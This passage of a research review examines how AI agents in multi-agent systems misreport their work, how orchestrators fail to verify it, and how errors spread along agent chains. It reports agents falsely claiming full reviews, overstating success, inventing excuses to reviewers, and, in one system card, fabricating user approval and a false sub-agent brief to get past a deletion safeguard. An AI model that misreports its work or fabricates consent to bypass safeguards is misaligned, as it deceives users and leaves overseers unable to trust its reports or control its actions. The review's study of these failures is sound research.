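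| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All 1,140 runs | 32% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

The ranking depends on how one counts reports that leave out unfinished work. Grok-4.6 rarely claimed a full review that it hadn't done, but it usually didn't mention that the review was incomplete either. A planner would probably take either a false claim or an omission to mean that the work was complete.

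Across all models, 409 runs falsely claimed a full review, while only 366 opened every file. More than half of all claims of a full review were therefore false, even if all 366 of those runs made one. These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce false claims, and they refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

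Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. The misses come from unread code rather than from the claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines and only 2% of the time when they hadn't, and runs that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%) than those that overclaimed. But a reader who is told that files were skipped can have them reviewed, while a reader who is falsely told that the review was complete has no reason to check.

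### Claims that go further than the evidence

In ordinary programming work, most false reports come from agents that have done some real work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between developers and coding agents on public software projects. They began with 1,221 passages that other researchers had marked as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept those where the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the error or corrected it. For 339 claims, they could tell from the records what had gone wrong.

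| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent says a task is done, but part of it is missing |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reports 14 open to-do items when there are 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent states a guess about a bug's cause as fact |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent cites a health check that tested an older version |

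In one case, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the project's main repository and reported "Done". But the pull request was tracking a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project, so it hadn't changed. The developer noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another branch name, which didn't help, and eventually found the right repository and checked that the update had arrived.

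The agent had inferred from a successful push that delivery had succeeded. In 16.5% of the claims, agents used a real but intermediate result in this way as proof that something worked. Another agent tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

Passing tests are especially easy to overinterpret. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks and identified 170 failures where code passed its unit tests but did not meet security requirements. An agent's report that all tests pass is accurate in such a case, but a planner would be wrong to conclude from it that the code is secure.

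An agent can also assume that something is correct because it looks familiar. In the proof-review task, some of Smyth and colleagues' agents certified a proof that contained a planted error. In their reports, they restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and described every step as justified, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification.

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 other work reports, compared each with its trace, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. This figure includes reports with only small errors, such as a wrong count. The developers may also not be typical, because they had all chosen to publish their logs.

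They also built FaithDetector, which has GPT-6 Astra check a report's claims against the trace, guided by the categories above. In a test on 2,356 claims that people had labelled, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was just asked whether it could find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. For example, only FaithDetector caught an agent's claim that a list had "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a "Load more" button.

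### Invented results

Outright invention seems to be rarer. Only 3.8% of the 339 claims misstated whether or when an action took place or what it changed. But the collection includes only errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted, and users may see no sign that a check was invented.

Some fabrications start with a fault elsewhere in the system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents 22 incidents in one continuously running agent system. In one of them, a logging bug saved an error page where a language model expected news items. The model mistook the page for news and wrote an analysis of a made-up "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The system sent the analysis to the user in a routine digest.

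Agents also make false claims to get past obstacles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes an operation that required the user's explicit approval before deleting anything. Fable 5.1 made up a quotation in which the user gave that approval. In another incident, a sub-agent refused to post a code review because a message from another agent wasn't the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new sub-agent with a brief that claimed to come from the user and to concern a review the user had written, although the user had written only "post". A safeguard blocked the command. Anthropic found such workarounds in less than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored, but they show that false claims can pass down a chain of agents as well as up it.

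### Why agents overclaim

The best-supported explanation is that training rewards agents for appearing to finish. Developers train agents partly by scoring their attempts at tasks and reinforcing whatever led to high scores. If the grader relies on the final report, an agent that admits to skipping 40 files may score lower than one that claims to have read them all. This makes little difference on easy tasks, because agents that claim to have finished usually have. Long or tedious tasks take much more effort to complete, but no more effort to report as complete.

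In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often skipped the harder parts of large tasks and presented the work as finished. He called this "apparent-success-seeking". When he asked directly whether the agent had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't, so in some sense it had that information when it wrote its report. Greenblatt doesn't think these models deliberately plan to deceive. He suspects the behaviour comes from a collection of habits that did well in training. His evidence is personal experience, mostly with difficult work that is hard to check, and he expected the problem to become much smaller within a year on tasks like his.

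More direct evidence comes from cases where researchers could link false claims to scoring. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues describe a model that was trained to simulate the output of software tools and learned to add assurances of success. The model judging it gave it higher scores, although the simulator's predictions were no more accurate.

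Fixing the rewards may not solve the problem. OpenAI trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, but when they left reviews incomplete in OverclaimBench, they still hid or denied it 94% of the time. Rewards could still be the cause, because honesty about impossible tasks may not carry over to tasks that are possible but tedious.

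Smyth and colleagues suggest a second possibility, in which the grader never rewarded a false claim. If the training tasks were easy enough that agents always did the work they reported, "finish the task" and "say that the task is finished" would have earned the same reward. An agent that had learned to say the task was finished would make false reports only later, when it failed to finish harder work. This is a form of goal misgeneralisation, where a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would distinguish this explanation from faulty grading.

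Context limits may explain some early stopping. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often finished just before its context ran out, and he suspects that training penalised long runs or cut them off. But context limits can't explain most of the OverclaimBench results, since the files fitted into the window. They also don't explain why an agent that stops early then hides it.

Rewards may not be needed to explain mistaken and inferred claims. Kraishan's results suggest that agents respond mainly to error messages and less to whether the content makes sense. In the proof-review task, agents seem to have reported what they expected to find instead of what was on the page. More honest agents would still make both kinds of error.

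Anthropic's own figures suggest that the most blatant false reports are becoming rarer. The company screened training runs for final reports that clearly contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.59% of runs for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6, between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent models, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. However, the rates themselves are a poor guide to difficult work. Anthropic flagged about 0.20% of Fable 5's runs across all its training tasks, while in OverclaimBench the same model falsely claimed a full review in 39% of runs. Anthropic's screening counts only clear-cut cases, and OverclaimBench uses tasks chosen because they provoke false claims.

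### When the reader is another agent

Nearly all of this evidence concerns reports written for people. Kraishan tested single agents with simulated users, and Yang and colleagues studied agents reporting to developers. They list sub-agents' reports to orchestrators as a question for future research. Sub-agents often run on the same models, so they very likely make the same errors, but the rates could be quite different.

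Smyth and colleagues came closest to measuring this. In another 1,200 runs of the same five tasks, they either required three Claude and three GPT models to use sub-agents or prohibited them from doing so.

| Result | Sub-agents prohibited | Sub-agents required |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects reported | 50% | 70% |
| Reviews that missed at least one file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Reviews that hid or denied a gap | 276 of 600 | 183 of 600 |
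| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 of 342 (19%) | 12 of 195 (6%) |

Delegation improved the reviews and made misleading reports less common overall. But when files went unread, the final report almost never mentioned it. One possible reason is that the orchestrator was never told. If a sub-agent opened half of its files and reported that it had reviewed them all, the orchestrator would unknowingly repeat the false claim. The study scored only the final report, so it can't show whether this happened. The increase in misleading reports among incomplete reviews was also clear only for the Claude models, because the GPT models almost never admitted a gap in either condition.

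In one case collected by Yang and colleagues, an orchestrator reported a sub-agent's tentative diagnosis as fact. A developer's app played no sound, and the sub-agent suggested that one component might not be receiving any audio. The orchestrator told the user that this component produced a stream without audio. Nothing in the trace had isolated the cause, so the sub-agent's caution was warranted.

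Sub-agents may also be less candid with other agents than with people. In Greenblatt's experience, when an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the agent often invented excuses such as time constraints, and these often satisfied the reviewer. The same agents were much more responsive when a human user even hinted that something was missing. An orchestrator would also find these false reports harder to catch than the researchers did, because it normally can't see the sub-agent's trace.

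## Why orchestrators accept bad work

When a worker wrongly reports success, the agent above it can still catch the error. Verification failures make up almost a quarter of the failures in MAST, which suggests that agents often fail to do so. An orchestrator may not check the work at all, or it may check something other than what the user needs. It can also reject correct work. These faults need different remedies, and making an orchestrator stricter can make it reject more good work.

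### What the orchestrator sees and what a check costs

An orchestrator normally sees only a worker's report, so it usually relies on that report to decide whether to accept the work. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a framework for splitting up research questions, the orchestrator reads its workers' reports as they arrive and uses them to decide whether to start more workers or finish.

Some checks are cheap, such as the query for altered records under legal hold in the address job. To confirm that all 1,200 corrections are right, the planner would have to match every address again, which is most of the worker's job. Reading the worker's trace would fill the context that delegation was supposed to keep short. As a rough rule, a check is worth making if

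$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the work contains a serious error, $d$ is the chance that the check finds it, $L$ is the harm the error would do and $c$ is the cost of the check. If one report in 20 hides a serious error and the check finds half of them, the check pays for itself when it costs less than a fortieth of the harm. But the orchestrator has to estimate $p$, and a confident report makes it look small.

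*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models and includes examples of delegated coding work. In these, the prompt asks the parent agent to verify the "load-bearing details" of a report before relying on them. This is sensible, but the parent has to recognise which details matter, and it can't verify a detail that the report left out.

### Teams that did not test the finished product

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when nobody checks the whole result. It followed up on *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues), which found that a group of agents can act against the safety training each of them received. For each of five Claude models, *Aligning AI Teams* compared single agents with teams on the same tasks.

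In one task, agents wrote software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to work from, and the researchers tested the software on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to $1,445 even if the software treats nobody else. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within budget.

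The team consisted of a project manager, which acted as the orchestrator, and eight coders. The manager divided the software into eight modules and assigned one to each coder. The coders couldn't message one another, but all nine agents shared a set of files and could run the software.

With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the team's software detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a model's gap on one task poorly predicted its gap on the other.

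### How responsibility got lost

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each leave helping to someone else. A coder whose brief covers one module may never run the complete software. It may also ignore a problem it notices because the problem is in another agent's module. Users often want agents to stay within their briefs, but in this case no agent's brief covered the finished product.

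To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the traces and record whether any agent had tested the complete software on real data, whether any had noticed patients going untreated, and whether any had tried to fix the problem. Claude had to support every "yes" with a quotation. On average, an agent noticed the harm in only 27% of the ordinary teams' runs.

They then estimated how much of the gap these three behaviours explain. Averaged over the five models, a single agent's safety score was 24.1 points higher than a team's. When the comparison took account of whether anyone had tested, noticed and tried to fix the problem, the difference shrank to 3.9 points:

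$$\text{share explained} = \frac{24.1 - 3.9}{24.1} \approx 84\%$$

Most of this drop came from the last step, trying to fix the problem. The 84% does not prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. The annotating model also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. On the news task, the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, which could be due to chance. The gap there must have another cause, which the study doesn't identify.

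### What helped the teams

The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the five models. The middle column gives the share of the gain on the sepsis task that testing, noticing and fixing explain.

| Change | Sepsis task | Share explained | News task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | +12.5 | 74% | +4.3 |
| Written safety specification | +15.2 | 6% | +5.3 |
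| Named safety lead | +26.4 | 76% | +1.5 |
| Specification and safety lead | +31.8 | 62% | +8.5 |
| Single agent in place of the team | +24.1 | 84% | +12.4 |

The group chat's average effect combines very different results. On the sepsis task, the group chat raised the score by 54 points with Mythos Preview and lowered it by 3 points with Opus 4.6.

Reviews and extra instructions did not reliably bring the teams back to the single agent's level either. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a separate reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everyone. They then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. They also tried telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety and, in another version, requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.

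A safety lead is one of the eight coders. The manager makes it responsible for the finished system and lets it change any file, so it has both a reason to test the whole product and the authority to repair it. The manager writes the safety specification before dividing the work and shares it with all the coders. The specification barely changed how often anyone tested the software, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious within its own module.

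Combining the two was the most reliable change, though on the news task with Opus 4.6 the team still scored 8 points below a single agent. On the sepsis task the combination scored higher than the ordinary single agent, but a higher safety score generally means a higher cost per patient.

The researchers tried the same remedies on teams that wrote consulting proposals. The ten requests ranged from waste management at a car factory to evading sanctions, and an AI model scored the proposals for ethics from 1 to 7. With Opus 4.1, teams scored lower than a single consultant. Adding an independent ethics lead raised their score above the single consultant's, and adding a safety document raised it further. With Opus 4.7 and prompts that put business first, teams scored between 0.8 and 1 point lower than the single consultant. The other models had smaller gaps. The scores exclude runs that produced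 no proposal (124 of 150 in one case), so they are weak evidence of how often agents declined the work.

### Checks that miss the error

Orchestrators with a dedicated verifier can still accept wrong answers. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 questions about data in files, databases, documents and web pages. In the orchestrated version, a planner without tools delegated parts of each question to specialist agents, which returned condensed results. A verifier then accepted each result or sent it back.

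Three of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, examined the data carefully when they worked alone. Orchestration lowered their accuracy by an average of 5 points and raised the cost per task by about 70%. Their verifiers approved 87% of the wrong answers.

The orchestrated agents had usually consulted every source they needed, so checking that they had opened the right files would not have revealed their mistakes. The most common mistake in the study, with or without orchestration, was picking the wrong part of the data. In one run without orchestration, Opus was asked for a region's research intensity and used a stored average instead of calculating it from totals. A verifier given only the result would see a plausible number from a relevant table.

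The agents also gave the reader fewer warnings. Under orchestration, the share of runs in which Opus expressed uncertainty fell by 35 percentage points, and Sonnet's fell by 29. When a question was ambiguous, the three models stated the assumptions behind their answer in 23% of runs when working alone but in only 8% with orchestration. A stated assumption is one of the few parts of a short report that can show the planner that a specialist misread the question.

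The same orchestration set-up raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by an average of 23 points, at four times the cost. Working alone, these models often answered without opening the data. Asking for evidence is therefore a useful check on an agent that might have none, but it does little to catch an agent that has drawn the wrong answer from real evidence.

### Correct answers that get discarded

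GPT-6 Astra's verifier tended to make the opposite mistake, rejecting good work. One question asked whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. Astra alone answered correctly in four model calls. With orchestration, its verifier rejected a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as a measure of fraud, and after 41 calls the system reported that the question couldn't be answered. On one of the five test sets, which combines database and web research, the planner gave up in this way on 15.5% of tasks.

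Groups can also discard a correct answer by voting. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond the Strongest LLM*, 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 answer the same questions. Each agent could propose an answer or vote for an existing one, and the agent whose answer won the vote wrote the final response. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, at least one agent was right in 95.5% of cases, but the final answer was right in only 87.4%. In 64% of the cases the group got wrong, at least one agent had the correct answer.

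The 95.5% is not a score that a better orchestrator could simply collect. Tian and colleagues calculated it with the answer key, which an orchestrator doesn't have. If $A$ is the share of questions on which some agent is right, and $s$ is how often the group then picks a right answer, the group's accuracy is

$$A \times s = 0.955 \times 0.915 \approx 0.874$$

An extra agent can raise $A$ just by guessing. GPQA's questions have four options, so at least one of four agents choosing at random would be right 68% of the time, since $1 - (3/4)^4 \approx 0.68$. Each agent would be right only 25% of the time, and nothing in their answers would show which one was right. To raise $s$, the orchestrator needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

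How well an answer is argued doesn't reliably show whether it is correct. In one example, four agents were asked how many stars in a list a certain telescope instrument could detect. Claude realised that the star Canopus was bright enough to overload the detector and correctly answered two. The others answered three, and the group chose Gemini's answer. The stated reason was that Gemini had noticed Canopus was too bright, but according to Tian and colleagues, only Claude had taken this into account.

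Early votes also influence later ones. When agents could see the votes already cast, the answer that received the first vote won 68% of the time, compared with 54% when votes were hidden.

Discussion didn't help much in a larger test. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining five answers to medical questions. A simple majority vote was right 41.1% of the time. A committee whose members reviewed one another's answers was right 42.2% of the time but used more than twice as many tokens. When the most common answer was wrong and a minority had the right one, the committee kept the wrong answer in 73% of those cases.

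A checking model can recover some of these answers. On stored sets of answers from five tests, Ji and colleagues raised accuracy from 63.8% to about 71% by combining the vote count with a model's ranking of the arguments. But the ranking was worst on questions where correct answers were rarest, which is where the majority most needed correcting. On those questions, the model ranked a correct answer above a wrong one less than half the time, which is worse than chance.

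Better selection also can't recover a right answer that no agent found. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), three agents answered multi-step questions from the MuSiQue test. In 83.1% of the cases where the majority was wrong, no agent had the right answer, compared with 36% of the group's errors in Tian and colleagues' GPQA test. Part of the difference is probably because MuSiQue gives no options to choose from, so a guess is seldom right.

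### Between trust and suspicion

Even an orchestrator that is told which agent to trust may not adopt that agent's answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) told teams of four agents which member had the most expertise on each question. On 100 GPQA questions, the teams scored 83%, compared with 76% when they weren't told who the expert was. They would have scored 88.8% if they had always adopted the named expert's answer.

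In other tasks, the researchers traced the loss to compromise. Teams had to rank items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon, and one agent had the expert reasoning. When that agent explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, another suggested eighth place as a middle position. Teams did worse the more they compromised. But compromise also protected them when one agent had instructions to sabotage the ranking. The team's result barely suffered, because the others diluted that agent's advice as they had diluted the expert's.

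Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a group could succeed only by listening to individual members. Four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, but facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. After a discussion, each agent voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model.

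Groups running on Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Four agents voting at random would give the better option at least three votes in about 31% of episodes, so for most of these models discussion was little or no better than chance. Anthropic compares this to human groups, where people often don't mention a fact that only they know, or don't press it once the others seem to agree. The experiment doesn't show how often the agents did each of these.

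Telling agents to take lone objections more seriously would also make them take more mistaken objections seriously. Anthropic makes this point by contrasting the experiment with cases where agents rely too much on an unreliable source. Making agents generally more trusting or more sceptical can't fix both problems, because either change makes one of them worse.

Suppose that in 100 cases one worker contradicts three others, and the lone worker is right in 30 of them. A planner that always follows the majority discards 30 correct findings, and one that always follows the lone worker accepts 70 errors. Following the lone worker only when it sounds confident reduces total mistakes only if confident workers are right more often.

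The planner can do better if it asks workers for evidence it can look up. If three workers report that an address is valid and a fourth says that the council has renamed the street, the council's notice can settle which report is right. The planner then doesn't need a general policy on whether to believe dissenters. However, it has to do an extra lookup, and the fourth worker has to mention the notice in its report.

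## How one error spreads to later agents

When an orchestrator accepts a wrong result, the next agent builds on it. Suppose the planner has passed on the worker's 84 guessed addresses as correct, and a billing agent later reads the database. The billing agent might notice that a street doesn't exist and correct the record. It might pass the error on by sending an invoice to the wrong house. Or it might make things worse by listing the customer as a late payer when no money arrives. Researchers have measured how often later agents correct errors, pass them on or make them worse, mostly in small artificial tasks. The outcome seems to depend largely on whether the later agent has anything to check the error against.

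### What happens to a wrong claim

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains in which two or three agents, one after another, revised an answer on a topic such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. They split every answer into single factual claims, scored how well the evidence supported each claim, and matched each claim to the closest one in the next agent's answer.

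| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Moved closer to the facts | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Kept, still wrong | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Made worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| True, but spoiled or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Changed in some other way | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Corrections were far more common than errors that got worse. But these agents had an unusually good chance to correct errors, because each one saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and the topics were well covered in the models' training. A sub-agent given only a brief has much less information to check against.

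The choice of models also affected the results. In three-agent chains, the average score for unsupported content fell from 0.42 in the first answer to 0.27 in the last. The averages for each model match the averages for each position, so GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and Llama 3 70B always went third. When Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 in last place. So revising earlier answers seems to help, but part of the improvement came from ending with a more cautious model. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.77, but it did not fall in the chains that ended with GPT-5.3.

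### Planting an error on purpose

A single error is hard to follow in natural failures because several often occur in one run. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) adds that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Researchers therefore introduce a known fault at a chosen point and watch what follows, a method called fault injection.

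They first need the correct output $y_i^*$ of every stage $i$. They then plant a fault at stage $k$, let the remaining stages run and compare each output $y_i$ with the correct one. The number of later stages that come out wrong is called the cascade radius:

$$r = \#\{\, i > k : y_i \neq y_i^* \,\}$$

If the planner leaves the 5% limit out of its brief, and this makes both the worker's edits and the billing agent's invoices wrong, the radius is 2. If the worker stops and asks about the unmatched addresses despite the missing limit, the radius is 0.

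An early study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), used software to corrupt one agent's messages to the rest of its group, by default changing a fifth of the lines in each message. According to the conference version, performance fell by 5.5% when one agent directed two others that could also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other layouts. These figures measure how much a planted error lowers final performance, but not how many stages the error passes through.

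### Which faults agents recover from

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) counted the stages. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of calculations in which each stage used the previous result, and used the prompt to introduce one of five faults. They then presented the same calculations as a loan application that passes from an intake officer to a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager. The table shows how often the final result was correct, with 30 runs per fault in each version.

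| Planted fault | Arithmetic | Loan application |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains wrong material | 0% | 0% |
| Sub-agents' outputs conflict | 0% | 0% |
| The agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When a tool failed in the arithmetic version, the agent did the calculation by hand. When an instruction was ambiguous, it sometimes worked out the intended operation. It never recovered from the other three faults, and retrying only reproduced them. This fits Kraishan's finding that agents respond much more often to explicit errors than to wrong results that look normal.

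Using a stronger model didn't change the pattern. On the arithmetic chain, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 all recovered from every tool failure but never from a polluted context or a premature action. Opus did recover from 10% of conflicting outputs, but it handled ambiguous instructions correctly in only 10% of runs, compared with 33% for Sonnet.

Chen and colleagues then varied the length of the chain. Leaving out tool failures, which never spread, the average number of corrupted stages rose from 0.93 at depth 3 to 4.67 at depth 7. Much of this growth is built into the task. Each stage needs the previous number, so an uncorrected error spoils everything after it, which at depth $D$ means $D-2$ stages in this set-up. Three of the four faults in the average always reached that maximum. At depth 7 they each corrupted 5 stages, while ambiguous instructions corrupted 3.7:

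$$\frac{3 \times 5 + 3.7}{4} \approx 4.67$$

The agent's behaviour could affect the count only when the instructions were ambiguous, and even there a simple calculation accounts for the growth. If the agent guesses the operation correctly 30% of the time and otherwise never recovers, the expected radius is $0.7 \times (D-2)$. That gives 0.7 stages at depth 3 and 3.5 at depth 7, close to the measured 0.7 and 3.7. So there is no sign that errors spread more easily in longer chains, where the same error has more later stages to affect.

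A further test suggests that the agent didn't recover because it rarely detected the error by itself. When Chen and colleagues allowed it to correct errors and also gave it the correct value from the previous stage, it recovered from 67% of the faults other than tool failures. When they allowed corrections but didn't provide the value, it recovered from only 8%. A single agent worked through all the stages, so the experiment imitates a chain of agents without any real handoffs.

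### Inherited errors and longer contexts

A later step can go wrong because it inherits a bad value, or because the model has become less reliable as the context has grown. To separate the two causes, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks in two ways in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*. In one, the model continued from its own earlier outputs, including any mistakes. In the other, they replaced the history with a correct one before every step.

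At each step, the model had to choose a tool according to whether the current number was odd or even, and pass that number to it. The tool turned it into a new number by a hidden formula. A step counted as correct if both the tool and the number were right. If $p$ is the accuracy with a correct history and $g$ is the accuracy with the model's own history, the share of accuracy lost to earlier mistakes is

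$$L = 1 - \frac{g}{p}$$

Both versions have histories of about the same length, so a longer context should affect them about equally. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

| Depth | Correct history ($p$) | Own history ($g$) | Lost to earlier mistakes ($L$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 39% |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 69% |
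| 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 68% |

Longer chains lowered accuracy by 22% even with a correct history (from 0.700 to 0.543), but by 75% when the history contained the model's own mistakes, so inherited errors caused most of the larger drop. In the six-step tasks, both versions began with 21 errors at the first step. The number stayed near 20 at every later step with a correct history, but rose to 40 with the model's own history.

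But the size of the loss depends partly on the scoring. Once the model sends a number to the wrong tool, it gets a wrong number back, and it can't work out the right one because the formula is hidden. Every later step then counts as wrong, however well the model handles it. None of the 869 steps that followed an error counted as correct.

Noorain and colleagues therefore rescored the stored answers, counting a step as correct if it was right for the number the model actually had. By this measure, an earlier error lowered accuracy by about 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and 32% for another small model, allam-2-7b, though both estimates are rough. So the models mostly applied the rule about as well as before, but to the wrong number. In a chain of agents, an inherited error would be hard to notice because the later work can be sound apart from the wrong input.

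Stronger models made fewer errors that could spread. Qwen3.6-27B made none in 298 steps, so the experiment can't show how it would have handled one. At depth 4, six of Llama 3.3 70B's seven errors came at the last step, where they couldn't affect later steps, so the model seemed immune to earlier mistakes. At depth 6, it lost 19% of its accuracy to them, although that figure comes from only 12 tasks. Short tests can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

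### Faults planted in complete systems

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 types of fault in multi-agent systems. The systems included MetaGPT, which passes software work down a fixed pipeline, and Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables and has one agent judge the answers and send bad ones back for revision. The table shows the share of tasks each system still solved with a fault planted, counting only tasks it had solved without one. The ranges cover GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.

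| Planted fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that can't be carried out | 44–56% | over 89% |
| Mixed-up roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague user instructions | at most 14% | 17–41% |
| An order to trust other agents' output | 0% | 6% (GPT-5), 71% (DeepSeek-V3) |

The loop gave the system a second chance to find an error before the error reached the end. It helped least when the user's instructions were defective, presumably because the judging agent had no reliable standard to check the answer against. But the two systems also did different work (programming and table questions), so the layout probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

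Access to earlier messages mattered too. When Jia and colleagues deleted important information, MetaGPT still solved over 90% of its tasks, because its agents share a pool of messages they can consult. Camel, in which two agents pass messages back and forth without such a pool, solved about 67%.

A stronger model helped only sometimes. When the planted fault was a made-up fact, MetaGPT solved 45% of its tasks with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3, because GPT-5 more often compared the claim with the original task. But GPT-5 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 in Table-Critic when ordered to trust other agents, because it obeyed and let errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the order and checked the answers anyway. An orchestrator that adds "the research agent has already verified this" to a brief could likewise cause the agent receiving it to skip a check.

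The study also measured separately whether the system repaired the immediate fault and whether it finished the task. With faulty tool calls, every attempted repair worked, but in the worst case only a little over 61% of those tasks succeeded. Each task ran only once per condition, so some might have failed on a second attempt even without a fault.

### Errors in runs that failed on their own

Planted faults may differ from the errors agents make themselves. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced natural errors through 95 failed runs, using Claude to read each trace and fill in a detailed form. The error typically entered early, after about 18% of the run. In ten runs the error was present from the start, because a manager agent had garbled the user's question or replaced it with a different one when briefing its team.

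In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, but the response never removed the error completely. Typically, the orchestrator made a new plan based on the same false belief, and the agents repeated the same loop. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out errors that agents caught in time and doesn't show how often agents repair errors in general. People also haven't checked most of Claude's annotations.

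### Finding the agent and the step at fault

To repair a system, a developer needs to know where an error began. In the address example, a developer who stopped at the first visible problem would blame the billing agent for the misdirected invoices, although the error began in the planner's brief.

Researchers call this search failure attribution. They usually look for the earliest step that would have saved the run if someone had corrected it. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as

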